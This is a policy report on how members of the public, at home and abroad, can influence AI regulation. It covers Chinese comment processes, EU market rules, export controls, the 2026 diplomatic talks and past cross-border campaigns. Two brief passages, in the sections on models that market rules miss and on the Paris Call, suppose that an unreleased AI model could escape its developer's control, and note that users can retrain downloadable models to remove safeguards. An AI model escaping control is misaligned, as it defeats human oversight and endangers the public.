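Public comment periods are the most direct official route to influencing national policy. China's Legislation Law normally requires the NPC's Standing Committee to publish draft laws submitted to it for at least 30 days. Ministries and the CAC usually allow about the same time for comments on their own rules. The period can be shorter for technical guidance. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) describes a draft from the national cybersecurity standards committee dated 17 April 2026, with comments due on 26 April.

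Anyone, including foreigners, can comment on draft rules. Unlike in the United States, however, agencies do not have to answer each significant point, and nobody can get a court to overturn a rule because the agency ignored a comment. The Cyberspace Administration of China does not normally publish the comments it receives, so outsiders cannot compare them with the final text.

A comment system can improve the government's image even if nobody acts on the comments. In a survey experiment reported in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), Truex told randomly chosen Chinese internet users about the National People's Congress's online comment system. Only those who were less educated and had little access to politics became more satisfied with the government and more likely to think it responsive. The experiment measured how people felt about being able to comment, not whether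 anyone read the comments.

Other research suggests that some comments do affect policy. *Listening and Learning* (Teets, 2024) cites a study of health policy in which the government was more likely to change a draft if more people asked for the change. La Vie des idées (2026), a French online magazine, describes work by Yoel Kornreich showing that people with a strong interest in a subject can influence official decisions, though only within a narrow range.

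The best-known recent example is the response to a draft law, unrelated to AI, that the NPC published in 2023. It would have let police punish people for wearing clothes that hurt "the feelings of the Chinese nation". Nearly 100,000 people commented, and several law professors publicly criticised the wording. The next draft left that phrase out. The professors may have mattered more than the number of comments, since they explained why such a vague offence would be easy to abuse.

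Teets reached a similar conclusion from China's Charity Law, which the legislature revised in 2023. Charities could send comments online, publicise their views in the media, publish reports from conferences or meet officials by invitation. The people Teets interviewed thought invited meetings worked best, but small groups without contacts in government rarely got one. Experts had asked for easier public fundraising, and the final law let charities apply for permission after one year instead of two. Their requests on tax got a much vaguer response. Teets mostly compared how often the experts and the drafts mentioned each subject. This cannot prove that the experts caused the changes, but the interviews also suggest that they did.

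Officials also control the timing, agenda and forum of a consultation and keep politically sensitive subjects out of it, according to The Diplomat's *The Rise and Fall of Democracy With Chinese Characteristics* (2022). People can comment on how chatbots should treat children because the CAC has published a draft about it, but there has been no comparable consultation on whether China should build superintelligence.

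### Why criticism may survive and organising may not

People who get no answer can complain on social media instead. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied what happens to such posts. They collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could reach them, and later found that about 13% had disappeared.

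Censors focused on events that could bring people together offline, and they removed posts about these events whether the posts supported or opposed the government. After Japan's nuclear accident in 2011, for example, a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation set off panic buying in China. Censors removed many posts about the salt, even though buying it was not an attack on the Communist Party. Criticism, even harsh criticism of leaders, did not make censors more likely to remove a post.

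King, Pan and Roberts argued that criticism helps the leadership find out which local officials are unpopular, while organising threatens the leadership itself. This also helps explain why officials in the county experiment were more likely to help a man who hinted at collective action, which they wanted to prevent. He made the hint on a government forum, and fewer than 5% of these forums published new posts before reviewing them. Officials would have treated a public call to gather outside the county offices differently.

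Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky reanalyzed the same data in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019). They found that much of the criticism censors had left online concerned subjects on which the government had asked for public opinion. Uninvited criticism was more likely to be censored. If they are right, censors may tolerate angry comments about a draft AI rule that is open for public comment but remove similar comments about the government's AI strategy.

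The rules have become stricter since 2011. From 2013, someone who posted a false and defamatory claim could face prison if other people reposted it 500 times. Platforms now have to verify users' real identities, and since 2022 they have shown users' approximate locations. In September 2025 the CAC began a two-month campaign against posts that stir up "negative emotions", including excessive pessimism. A post saying that AI will leave young people without jobs could plausibly fall under that description. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2013 study at the same scale, so it is hard to say how much criticism stays online today.

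### Delivery riders and their algorithms

The clearest case of public anger influencing Chinese rules on AI began with food delivery. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a report on how Meituan and Ele.me used algorithms to set delivery riders' deadlines. The maximum time for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders ran red lights and rode against traffic to avoid penalties, and some died in accidents.

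The report spread widely, and the companies responded within two days. Ele.me offered customers a button to say they could wait a few more minutes. Many people mocked this for making customers responsible for a problem the company had created. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility. In July 2021 seven government bodies told platforms not to judge riders by the "strictest algorithm" and to relax delivery times. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when algorithms assign their orders.

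The outcry did not create those rules by itself. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment traces them to 2017, when Party media attacked the news app Toutiao for letting algorithms decide what people read. The Party was originally worried about controlling information. The protections for workers came later and closely match the complaints in the magazine, so public anger probably affected them. That anger also came at a convenient time, because the government was already restraining large technology companies for its own reasons.

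The authorities treated riders who organised very differently from journalists who wrote about them. In February 2021 Beijing police detained Chen Guojiang, a rider who ran chat groups with more than 14,000 members and helped colleagues in disputes with the platforms, and held him for almost a year. By then the government was already preparing to meet some of the riders' demands, which fits King, Pan and Roberts's finding that censors object more to people acting together on a complaint than to the complaint itself.

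### The lawsuit against Hangzhou Safari Park

Guo Bing, a law lecturer, bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park in 2019 and agreed to enter by fingerprint. A few months later the park told visitors that they would have to use facial recognition, and Guo sued. In November 2020 a court awarded him 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data. In April 2021 an appeal court ordered the park to delete his fingerprint data as well.

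The courts treated the case mainly as a breach of contract, because the park had changed the terms after Guo paid. They did not ban businesses in general from scanning faces. Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier judgments the way British and American courts do, so the decision by itself protected few other people.

But the case drew a lot of attention, and people called it China's first lawsuit over facial recognition. In July 2021, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that treats unnecessary face scans in places such as shops and hotels as a violation of personal rights. A national law on personal information followed in August. Since June 2025, CAC rules have generally barred businesses from making face scans the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work, which is very close to what Guo wanted.

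Lawmakers were already working on the personal information law when Guo sued, so his case cannot have started it. The case may have encouraged the court to issue its guidance and made facial recognition harder to ignore. Guo also benefited from suing a zoo, since a similar suit against the police would have been much less likely to succeed.

### What changed in the 2023 rules on generative AI

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services such as chatbots and invited comments until 10 May. The final version, which six other government bodies also signed, came out in July and took effect on 15 August. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) describes the revision as significant, and nearly all of the main changes made compliance easier for companies.

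| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take steps to improve its quality |
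| Banned content that a model produces | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, for example by retraining, with no three-month limit |
| Fines | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty | No amounts given, and existing laws apply |

Some of these changes were almost unavoidable, because no developer could guarantee that a language model's output would always be true. Interpreted strictly, the draft would have banned every chatbot in the country, as companies and legal scholars pointed out during the comment period. The final text kept the ban on politically unacceptable content, which mattered most to the Party.

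The economy was probably another reason for the softer text. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, connect it to the leadership's wish to revive growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The CAC's co-signatories on the final rules included the state planning agency and the ministries for science and industry, which have more interest in promoting AI than in regulating its output.

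There is no sign that ordinary people asked for weaker rules. The Chinese poll on a pause, conducted that month, found overwhelming support for mandatory rules, though the poll had weaknesses and included no question about the draft. If public opinion had been the main influence on the final text, the changes would more likely have made the rules stricter. The comments are not public, so nobody outside the government can tell how many came from companies.

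### Newer drafts

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional ties with users. According to Scientific American, the draft would have banned these chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm and from producing gambling-related, obscene or violent content. People could comment by email or post until 25 January 2026, according to the agency's notice (2025). The rules took effect in July 2026, according to *AI Monthly* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree.

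Public worry may have helped start this process, even if the comments changed little. Jia and Long (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, wrote that media reports of extreme incidents involving such services had made the government act faster. Journalists and distressed families can therefore influence what the CAC regulates before there is a draft to comment on. But the lawyers did not say which incidents they meant, and Chinese officials could also have read about lawsuits against companies in other countries over similar products.

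Two further drafts in 2026 dealt with everyday harms. In July the CAC published a draft law on cyberbullying that covers abuse carried out with AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). It would also require schools to teach pupils how to prevent cyberbullying (Milwaukee Sun's *China drafts new law to curb cyberbullying*). Comments on it closed on 28 August. A September draft on protecting children online would set different rules for different ages, according to China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026).

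Cities also make rules. Merits & Tree reports that Hangzhou and Xiamen invited comments on draft AI regulations in July 2026. Both drafts are titled as measures to promote the AI industry, so they may be more useful to start-ups seeking support than to residents worried about risk. But Alibaba and DeepSeek are based in Hangzhou, so a local regulation there could affect companies that matter well beyond the city.

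### Scientists and policy advisers

On catastrophic AI risk, a small group of scientists and former officials has had far more visible influence than the public. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to examine how this group set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

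The association's best-known members have both scientific standing and access to officials. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, is closely connected to the association, although its website does not list her.

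Some Chinese academics have concerns that go well beyond the everyday harms that China's AI rules mostly address. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and warned that it would eliminate humanity "if we don't do anything". Someone without Yao's reputation might have attracted less interest, or more attention from censors. Academics are among the main people who bring policy ideas to China's leadership, and university heads are usually Party officials.

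The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute developed over several years. In 2021 an advisory body chaired by Xue published ethical norms for the science ministry, including that AI should always remain under human control. Several Chinese scientists signed international statements on extinction risk in 2023. That November China took part in the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. In June 2024 Chinese researchers at a Beijing conference said they would like one too.

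A month later the Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision system, without explaining which risks it had in mind. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become the national institute. The government avoided choosing between them by supporting a network, which includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. The network first appeared publicly in Paris in February 2025.

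The scientists got their institution, CnAISDA, but it has had little power at home. The British and American institutes test frontier models. CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions abroad and advises the government, though some of its members test models separately. Singer and colleagues suspect that the leadership supported it largely to gain a place in international talks. They also thought that a 2025 speech by Xi might reflect the group's ideas, but he could have repeated its language without adopting the policies it recommends.

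Experts are also ahead of other citizens in contributing to the comprehensive AI law that China still lacks. The State Council said in 2023 that it would work towards one, and legal scholars had published a model draft by that August. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reported that an official at the state planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up the legislation. State media have also asked law professors for their views, for example in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026).

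Four days after that promise, Zhejiang University published the second version of its own proposed law. According to a news report translated by Cowhig (2026), the draft deals in detail with AI agents that act for a user. An agent could do only what its user had authorised, so one asked to compare prices at two restaurants could not then order and pay for a meal. The user could suspend or withdraw permission at any time.

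The public has had no official text to comment on yet. Once a draft reaches the NPC's Standing Committee, people should normally get at least 30 days to comment. By then scholars and ministries will have spent several years deciding what the law should cover, and changing an article will be easier than adding a subject they left out. Someone in China who wants the law to address loss of control over AI may therefore do better to write to one of the professors now than to wait for the comment period.

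## Reaching a foreign government directly or through one's own

Most official channels are meant for voters or residents, but a few are open to anyone. The law rarely stops people from sending an opinion to a foreign government, but it is much stricter about money and organised campaigning. Even where foreigners may speak, officials may give them little attention, because people who can't vote in a country's elections can do little to help or harm its politicians' careers.

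### What the law allows

| Channel | Foreigner living abroad | Foreigner living in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on a US federal rule | Yes | Yes |
| Donation to a US candidate | No | Only permanent residents |
| Petition to the European Parliament | The Parliament files it separately and may choose to look at it | Yes |
| European Citizens' Initiative | No | Only citizens of an EU country |
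| Petition to the UK Parliament | No | Yes |
| European Commission or UK government consultation | Usually | Yes |
| Comment on a Chinese draft rule | Yes | Yes |

In the United States, agencies must consider significant comments on proposed rules, including comments from abroad. A teacher in Nairobi, for example, could have commented on the Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal to require developers of frontier AI to report regularly on their training and safety tests. But the proposal depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so even an excellent comment would not have saved it.

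US law bars everyone except citizens and permanent residents from donating to candidates or paying for campaign advertising in federal, state and local elections. In 2011 a federal court rejected a challenge to the ban by two foreigners living in New York, but held that the ban did not cover speech about political issues. The teacher in Nairobi could therefore pay for an advertisement calling for an AI treaty, but not for one urging people to vote against a particular senator.

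The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers people who do political work inside the United States at the request, or under the direction, of a government, group or individual abroad. They have to register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities and funding. Someone in Nairobi who writes to a senator on their own behalf does not have to register. If a Kenyan campaign group asked an American one to lobby Congress for it, the American group would need legal advice, though it might be exempt if it registered as an ordinary lobbyist. In February 2025 the Justice Department limited criminal charges under the act to cases that resemble espionage, but a later administration could reverse that.

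Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, in force since July 2025, is narrower. It applies to people who act at the direction of a foreign state, so it does not cover most private campaigners.

Foreigners influence American policy, but most of the evidence is about professional lobbying. In 2006 the economists Kishore Gawande, Pravin Krishna and Michael Robbins found that American trade barriers were lower where foreign interests lobbied more. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials take an unpaid foreigner's letter about AI less seriously than an American's.

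In Europe, expertise can matter more than citizenship. The European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI drew more than 1,200 responses, some of them from the United States, China and India. When the Commission later asked independent experts to draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, one of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. People without Bengio's reputation may do better to ask for documents. American and British freedom of information laws let anyone in the world request government records, and the agency has to reply, though it can withhold some records.

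### Foreign opinions in China

Foreigners can email comments on drafts from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), just as residents can. The official text is in Chinese, and a comment in another language is less likely to be read. There is no public record of how many comments come from abroad.

Foreign companies have better access through their chambers of commerce, which send detailed comments and meet officials, with mixed results. In August 2016, 46 business groups from several countries asked China's premier to change a draft cybersecurity law. The legislature passed it three months later with most of the provisions the groups disliked. But in March 2024 the CAC relaxed its rules on sending data abroad, as foreign chambers had requested for years. China was also trying to attract foreign investment at the time, so it may have done this largely for its own reasons. Chambers usually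 want lighter rules, so they are unlikely to help someone who wants China to restrict its most powerful models. They might support common testing standards, which would save their members money.

Foreigners who live in Shanghai can also comment on draft laws through a contact point in Hongqiao, a neighbourhood with many foreign residents, and some have done so. The legislative staff of the National People's Congress (NPC) opened it in 2015. Xi Jinping praised the contact point during a visit in 2019, so officials have good reason to show that it works. They publicise residents' suggestions that later appeared in laws, but outsiders can't check whether the suggestions caused the changes. The contact point also deals mainly with laws before the national legislature, while most of China's AI rules come from the CAC.

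Organisations face much tighter limits than individuals. Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign nonprofit working in mainland China must either register an office with the police and find an approved Chinese body to sponsor it, or carry out temporary activities through a Chinese partner. Foreign nonprofits may not engage in or fund political activities, a term the law doesn't define. Chinese people and groups may not act for an unregistered foreign nonprofit or take its money for activities in the country. A campaign group in London could tell its members how to email the CAC, but it would break the law by paying someone in Beijing to collect comments.

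The law treats ordinary exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities separately, which gives researchers more freedom than campaigners. Foreigners who get into trouble can usually leave China, but their Chinese contacts can't, so a foreign campaigner should let those contacts decide how much risk to take.

### Asking one's own government to act

In the indirect route, citizens use the channels open to residents to persuade their own government to act. That government must then have something that the foreign developer wants, such as customers or computer chips, or that the developer's government wants. The developer has to decide that complying is better than going without. Its changes must also reach the model that worried people, which may not be the one it sells.

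A market-access rule is a condition that a foreign product must meet before anyone may sell or use it in a country. The EU AI Act contains many such rules. It applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to some foreign companies whose systems produce results for use in the EU. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

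Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers are a serious threat to a company with many European customers, but matter much less to one with no customers or money there.

Italy's action against DeepSeek shows that a regulator can move fast but may achieve little. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company's chatbot became popular worldwide, the consumer organisation Euroconsumers complained to Italy's data protection authority about its handling of personal data. The authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing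 Italian users' data. By then DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's app stores in Italy.

The process took days and began with the kind of complaint any citizen can make. But the order concerned personal data, not whether the model was dangerous. It also did not affect the downloadable versions, and other companies could offer the model on their own servers.

Italy's competition authority got more cooperation from DeepSeek. It investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot's answers might be false, and closed the case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. A developer may agree to an easy change even if it denies being subject to European law.

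A company's presence in Europe probably matters more than its nationality. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, tens of millions of euros for collecting people's photographs from the internet. The authorities have struggled to collect the money from Clearview, which has no offices in the EU and rejects their jurisdiction.

### When European rules spread

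Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how markets spread EU rules to the rest of the world. Companies sometimes follow an EU rule everywhere because this is easier than making a separate product for Europe. Bradford argues that five conditions make this likely. The market must be large, and its regulators must have both the capacity to enforce rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must target something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as investors' money. The company must also find it impractical or too expensive to treat the European market separately.

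The last two conditions explain why the effect varies so much. Apple switched its new iPhones to the EU's common charging port worldwide because making two kinds of phone would have been expensive. Software is easier to vary by region. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers everywhere, while Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe to terms governed by American law.

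A company's choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let E be its yearly profit from the EU before the cost of a new rule, K the cost of complying there, S the extra cost of keeping a separate European version, and W the cost of applying the rule everywhere else. The company will stay in the EU if

E > K + the smaller of S and W.

If the company stays, the rule spreads when W is smaller than S. Suppose that E is €300 million, K is €50 million and S is €20 million. A safety test might have a W of only €5 million, because a model tested for Europe doesn't need to be tested again for Texas, so the company would follow the rule everywhere. A ban on a profitable feature might have a W of €100 million, so the company would remove the feature only in Europe. A company that earned just €40 million in Europe would leave in either case.

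Tests of the model itself are therefore more likely to help people outside Europe than rules about warnings or consent screens. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in a 2022 report that some of the EU's planned AI rules would spread in this way, especially among large American companies. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution was more sceptical, and expected a stronger effect on AI built into international products and online platforms than on systems that companies adapt to each country.

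Other governments may also copy EU law, which Bradford treats as a separate form of the Brussels effect. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that this could disappoint Europeans, because the AI Act relies heavily on methods from product-safety law, and countries that copy it may leave out the protections for people's rights that other EU laws provide.

Companies and governments can also push back. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it excluded companies based in the EU from the licence for some Llama models that handle images as well as text. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Three months later the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure may not have been decisive.

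### Models that market rules miss

European rules have the least influence over models that a company never sells. A frontier developer may use its strongest model to write code or do research months before any customer sees it, and the model could escape the developer's control during that time. The AI Act generally covers models on the EU market, and its preamble excludes a model used only for internal work if that work isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect people's rights in the EU. European rules can still affect such a model indirectly, for example if it later goes on sale and the developer has to show how it managed risks during development.

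The AI Act is harder to enforce for models that people can download freely. It still applies when a developer makes such a model available in the EU, though it exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some paperwork. But a developer that gives its model away may earn nothing in Europe, in which case E in the formula is close to zero and the developer has little to lose by ignoring the rule. Regulators can act against a European company that hosts the model or builds it into a product, but they can't do much about private copies, which users can retrain to remove the safeguards.

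Market rules give Europeans more leverage over American companies than over Chinese ones, because Chinese developers more often make their models downloadable. The difference could shrink if Chinese developers keep more of their best models closed, or if they start to depend on European business customers who want proof of compliance.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict foreign developers' access to products they need. American rules limit which advanced AI chips China can obtain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to sell those machines to China. American pressure influenced that policy, so one government's controls can depend on another's cooperation.

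The US government tightened its chip rules again in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

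Controls of this kind can delay a dangerous model, but they don't require anyone to test it. They slow careful Chinese developers as much as careless ones. They may also encourage China to build a chip industry that foreign governments can't influence. For a citizen worried about safety, controls would be more useful if a government offered to relax them in return for inspections, but the American government has mainly presented them as a way to stay ahead and protect national security.

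### International talks in late 2026

Negotiation is the only indirect route that could in principle cover unreleased models in both the United States and China. In late 2026 there were many talks but few binding commitments.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country discuss AI rules, and a scientific panel is meant to give them shared evidence. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. Neither body can order a company or country to do anything.

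António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in September that isolated pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

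The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and on ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The United States and China could each veto a binding Council resolution. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, which leaves the one-year deadline to a successor.

France hosted a smaller effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. Its text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment therefore covers the period before release, which market rules largely miss. For downloadable models, developers only acknowledge the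 risk that people may remove the safeguards.

The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The countries include France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies instead. Neither list includes a Chinese company. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk and no penalties for breaking the promises.

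The United States and China also held their first dialogue on AI in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the dialogue to include shared testing methods and a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place.

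At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions AI safety and human control but no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

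The agreement will not require any company to test a chatbot or stop training a model, even if both countries honour it. The incident channel could matter more for catastrophic AI risk, because an early warning might help the other country contain a model that had escaped. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### One French citizen and two labs

Claire is a hypothetical French citizen who works as a nurse in Lyon. She fears that people may lose control of advanced AI and wants to influence both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

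| Claire's route | Where it can fail with OpenAI | Where it can fail with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the company or stop using its service | It can ignore her, and one lost customer hardly matters | It can ignore her, and its models are free to download |
| Write to lawmakers in the company's country | Congressional offices give priority to constituents | NPC deputies have no reason to answer her |
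| Comment on a draft rule there | There may be no draft on her concern, or the agency may abandon it | The CAC need not reply, and its drafts rarely deal with catastrophe |
| Complain to the French data protection authority | Ireland's authority normally leads, and the complaint must be about personal data | France can act alone but may not be able to enforce its order |
| Press for stricter EU rules or enforcement | The EU may do nothing, or the rules may miss unreleased models | The company may leave the EU, and copies of its models would remain |
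| Ask France to support export controls | France is unlikely to restrict supplies to an American company | Controls may slow the company without making it more careful |
| Ask France to negotiate | The company signed the Paris Call, but the US government did not | Neither the company nor China signed |

Data protection law gives France a more direct role with DeepSeek than with OpenAI. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment usually leads on complaints, and OpenAI's main establishment is in Ireland. DeepSeek has no EU establishment, so any national authority can act by itself, as Italy's did. The lack of a European office also makes orders against DeepSeek harder to enforce.

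If Claire were a Brazilian living in Lyon, she could still petition the European Parliament and complain to the French authority, but she couldn't vote in French or European elections or sign a European Citizens' Initiative. Her letters would therefore put less electoral pressure on politicians.

For OpenAI, EU rules look like Claire's best route, because the company has European customers and the Commission can fine it. But several things have to go right, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose that a campaign she joins has a 20% chance of winning a stricter testing rule. If OpenAI then has an 80% chance of complying, and the rule has a 50% chance of covering the model that matters, the chance of success is

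0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8%.

For DeepSeek, she might put the chance of compliance at 40% and of covering the right model at 25%. The result is then

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 2%.

The figures are invented, but they show why a bigger campaign isn't always the best use of her time. Raising the chance of the rule passing from 20% to 30% would lift the OpenAI result from 8% to 12%. Making sure the rule covered unreleased models could lift it to 16%, if this didn't make the rule harder to pass.

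With DeepSeek, Claire probably depends more on diplomacy. On 21 September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Claire could ask her deputy in the National Assembly to put a written question to the government about why France didn't sign and whether it would support a framework that also bound China. Ministers are supposed to answer within two months, though they often take longer.

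## What past campaigns across borders achieved

Foreigners have sometimes helped change policy in the Soviet Union and China. Those who succeeded usually had access to senior officials or worked with people in the country who wanted the same thing. Since 2023, people worried about AI have copied some of these methods, but so far they have produced many more joint statements than rules.

### The boomerang pattern

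The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described the best-known route for influence across borders in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). A group that fails to influence its own government tells allies abroad about the problem, and they persuade their own governments or an international body to press the group's government. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern, because the demand leaves the country and returns with more force. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* summarizes the sequence as local, international and local again.

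Argentina in the late 1970s is one of their main examples. The military government was kidnapping and killing its opponents, and relatives of the missing gave evidence to human rights groups abroad. The United States cut military aid and held up a loan until Argentina agreed to let in a human rights commission. Disappearances then fell, though by then the government had also crushed most of the armed opposition.

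Keck and Sikkink expected such campaigns to do best when the harm is physical, the victims are vulnerable, and it is easy to see who is responsible. Denying people equal legal rights, as South Africa did under apartheid, can also rouse foreigners. A campaign also needs many well-connected groups with reliable information, and the government it targets must want something that outsiders can withhold, such as aid, trade or a good reputation.

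AI meets these conditions only in part. A teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot fits the first condition fairly well. Human extinction doesn't, because nobody has been hurt yet and several companies in two countries might share the blame. China needs no foreign aid, and its economy is large enough to withstand a good deal of pressure. But it wants a place in international talks on AI, which gives outsiders a little influence.

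The bigger problem is that few people in China have organised around AI risk. *Political Openness and Transnational Activism* (2006) describes a closed political system at home as one of the most widely accepted preconditions for campaigns across borders. But a system can be so closed that nobody dares to form a group and ask for help. China's limits on foreign nonprofits also make it hard for a campaign like PauseAI to support a branch there.

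Outsiders can also start a campaign and bring in local partners later, an approach that *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) calls an "inverse" boomerang. A campaign that local people started can plausibly claim to represent them. A London group with a handful of Chinese supporters would have a much weaker claim to represent people in China, and Chinese officials could easily present it as foreign interference.

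Scientists are the most likely local partners for a campaign on AI in China. Some already advise the government, so they are not really shut out of policymaking. They seem to use their foreign contacts more to gain standing at home than to bring foreign pressure on Beijing.

Keck and Sikkink also distinguished five kinds of success. A campaign may put an issue on the agenda, change what governments say, change official procedures, change policy, or change what governments do. The early steps don't guarantee the later ones. For example, China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

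### Four cases compared

| Case | Who acted | What changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | American and Soviet scientists and doctors | The Soviet Union stopped testing for about a year and a half | Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to save money and put Washington on the spot |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Campaign groups, with Canada and other governments | Most countries banned antipersonnel mines, but not the United States or China | The Cold War had ended, and many armies had little use for mines |
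| Air readings in Beijing, 2008–12 | The US embassy and Chinese internet users | China set a standard for fine particles and published its own readings | People could see the smog, and officials were already revising the standards |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018–21 | Chinese and foreign scientists | China made it a crime to implant edited embryos | The scandal itself embarrassed the government |

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista describes the first case in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and extended the halt several times, although the United States kept testing. One of his advisers, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, was in regular contact with American scientists who wanted a test ban. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown had a similar ally in Yevgeny Chazov, who treated Soviet leaders.

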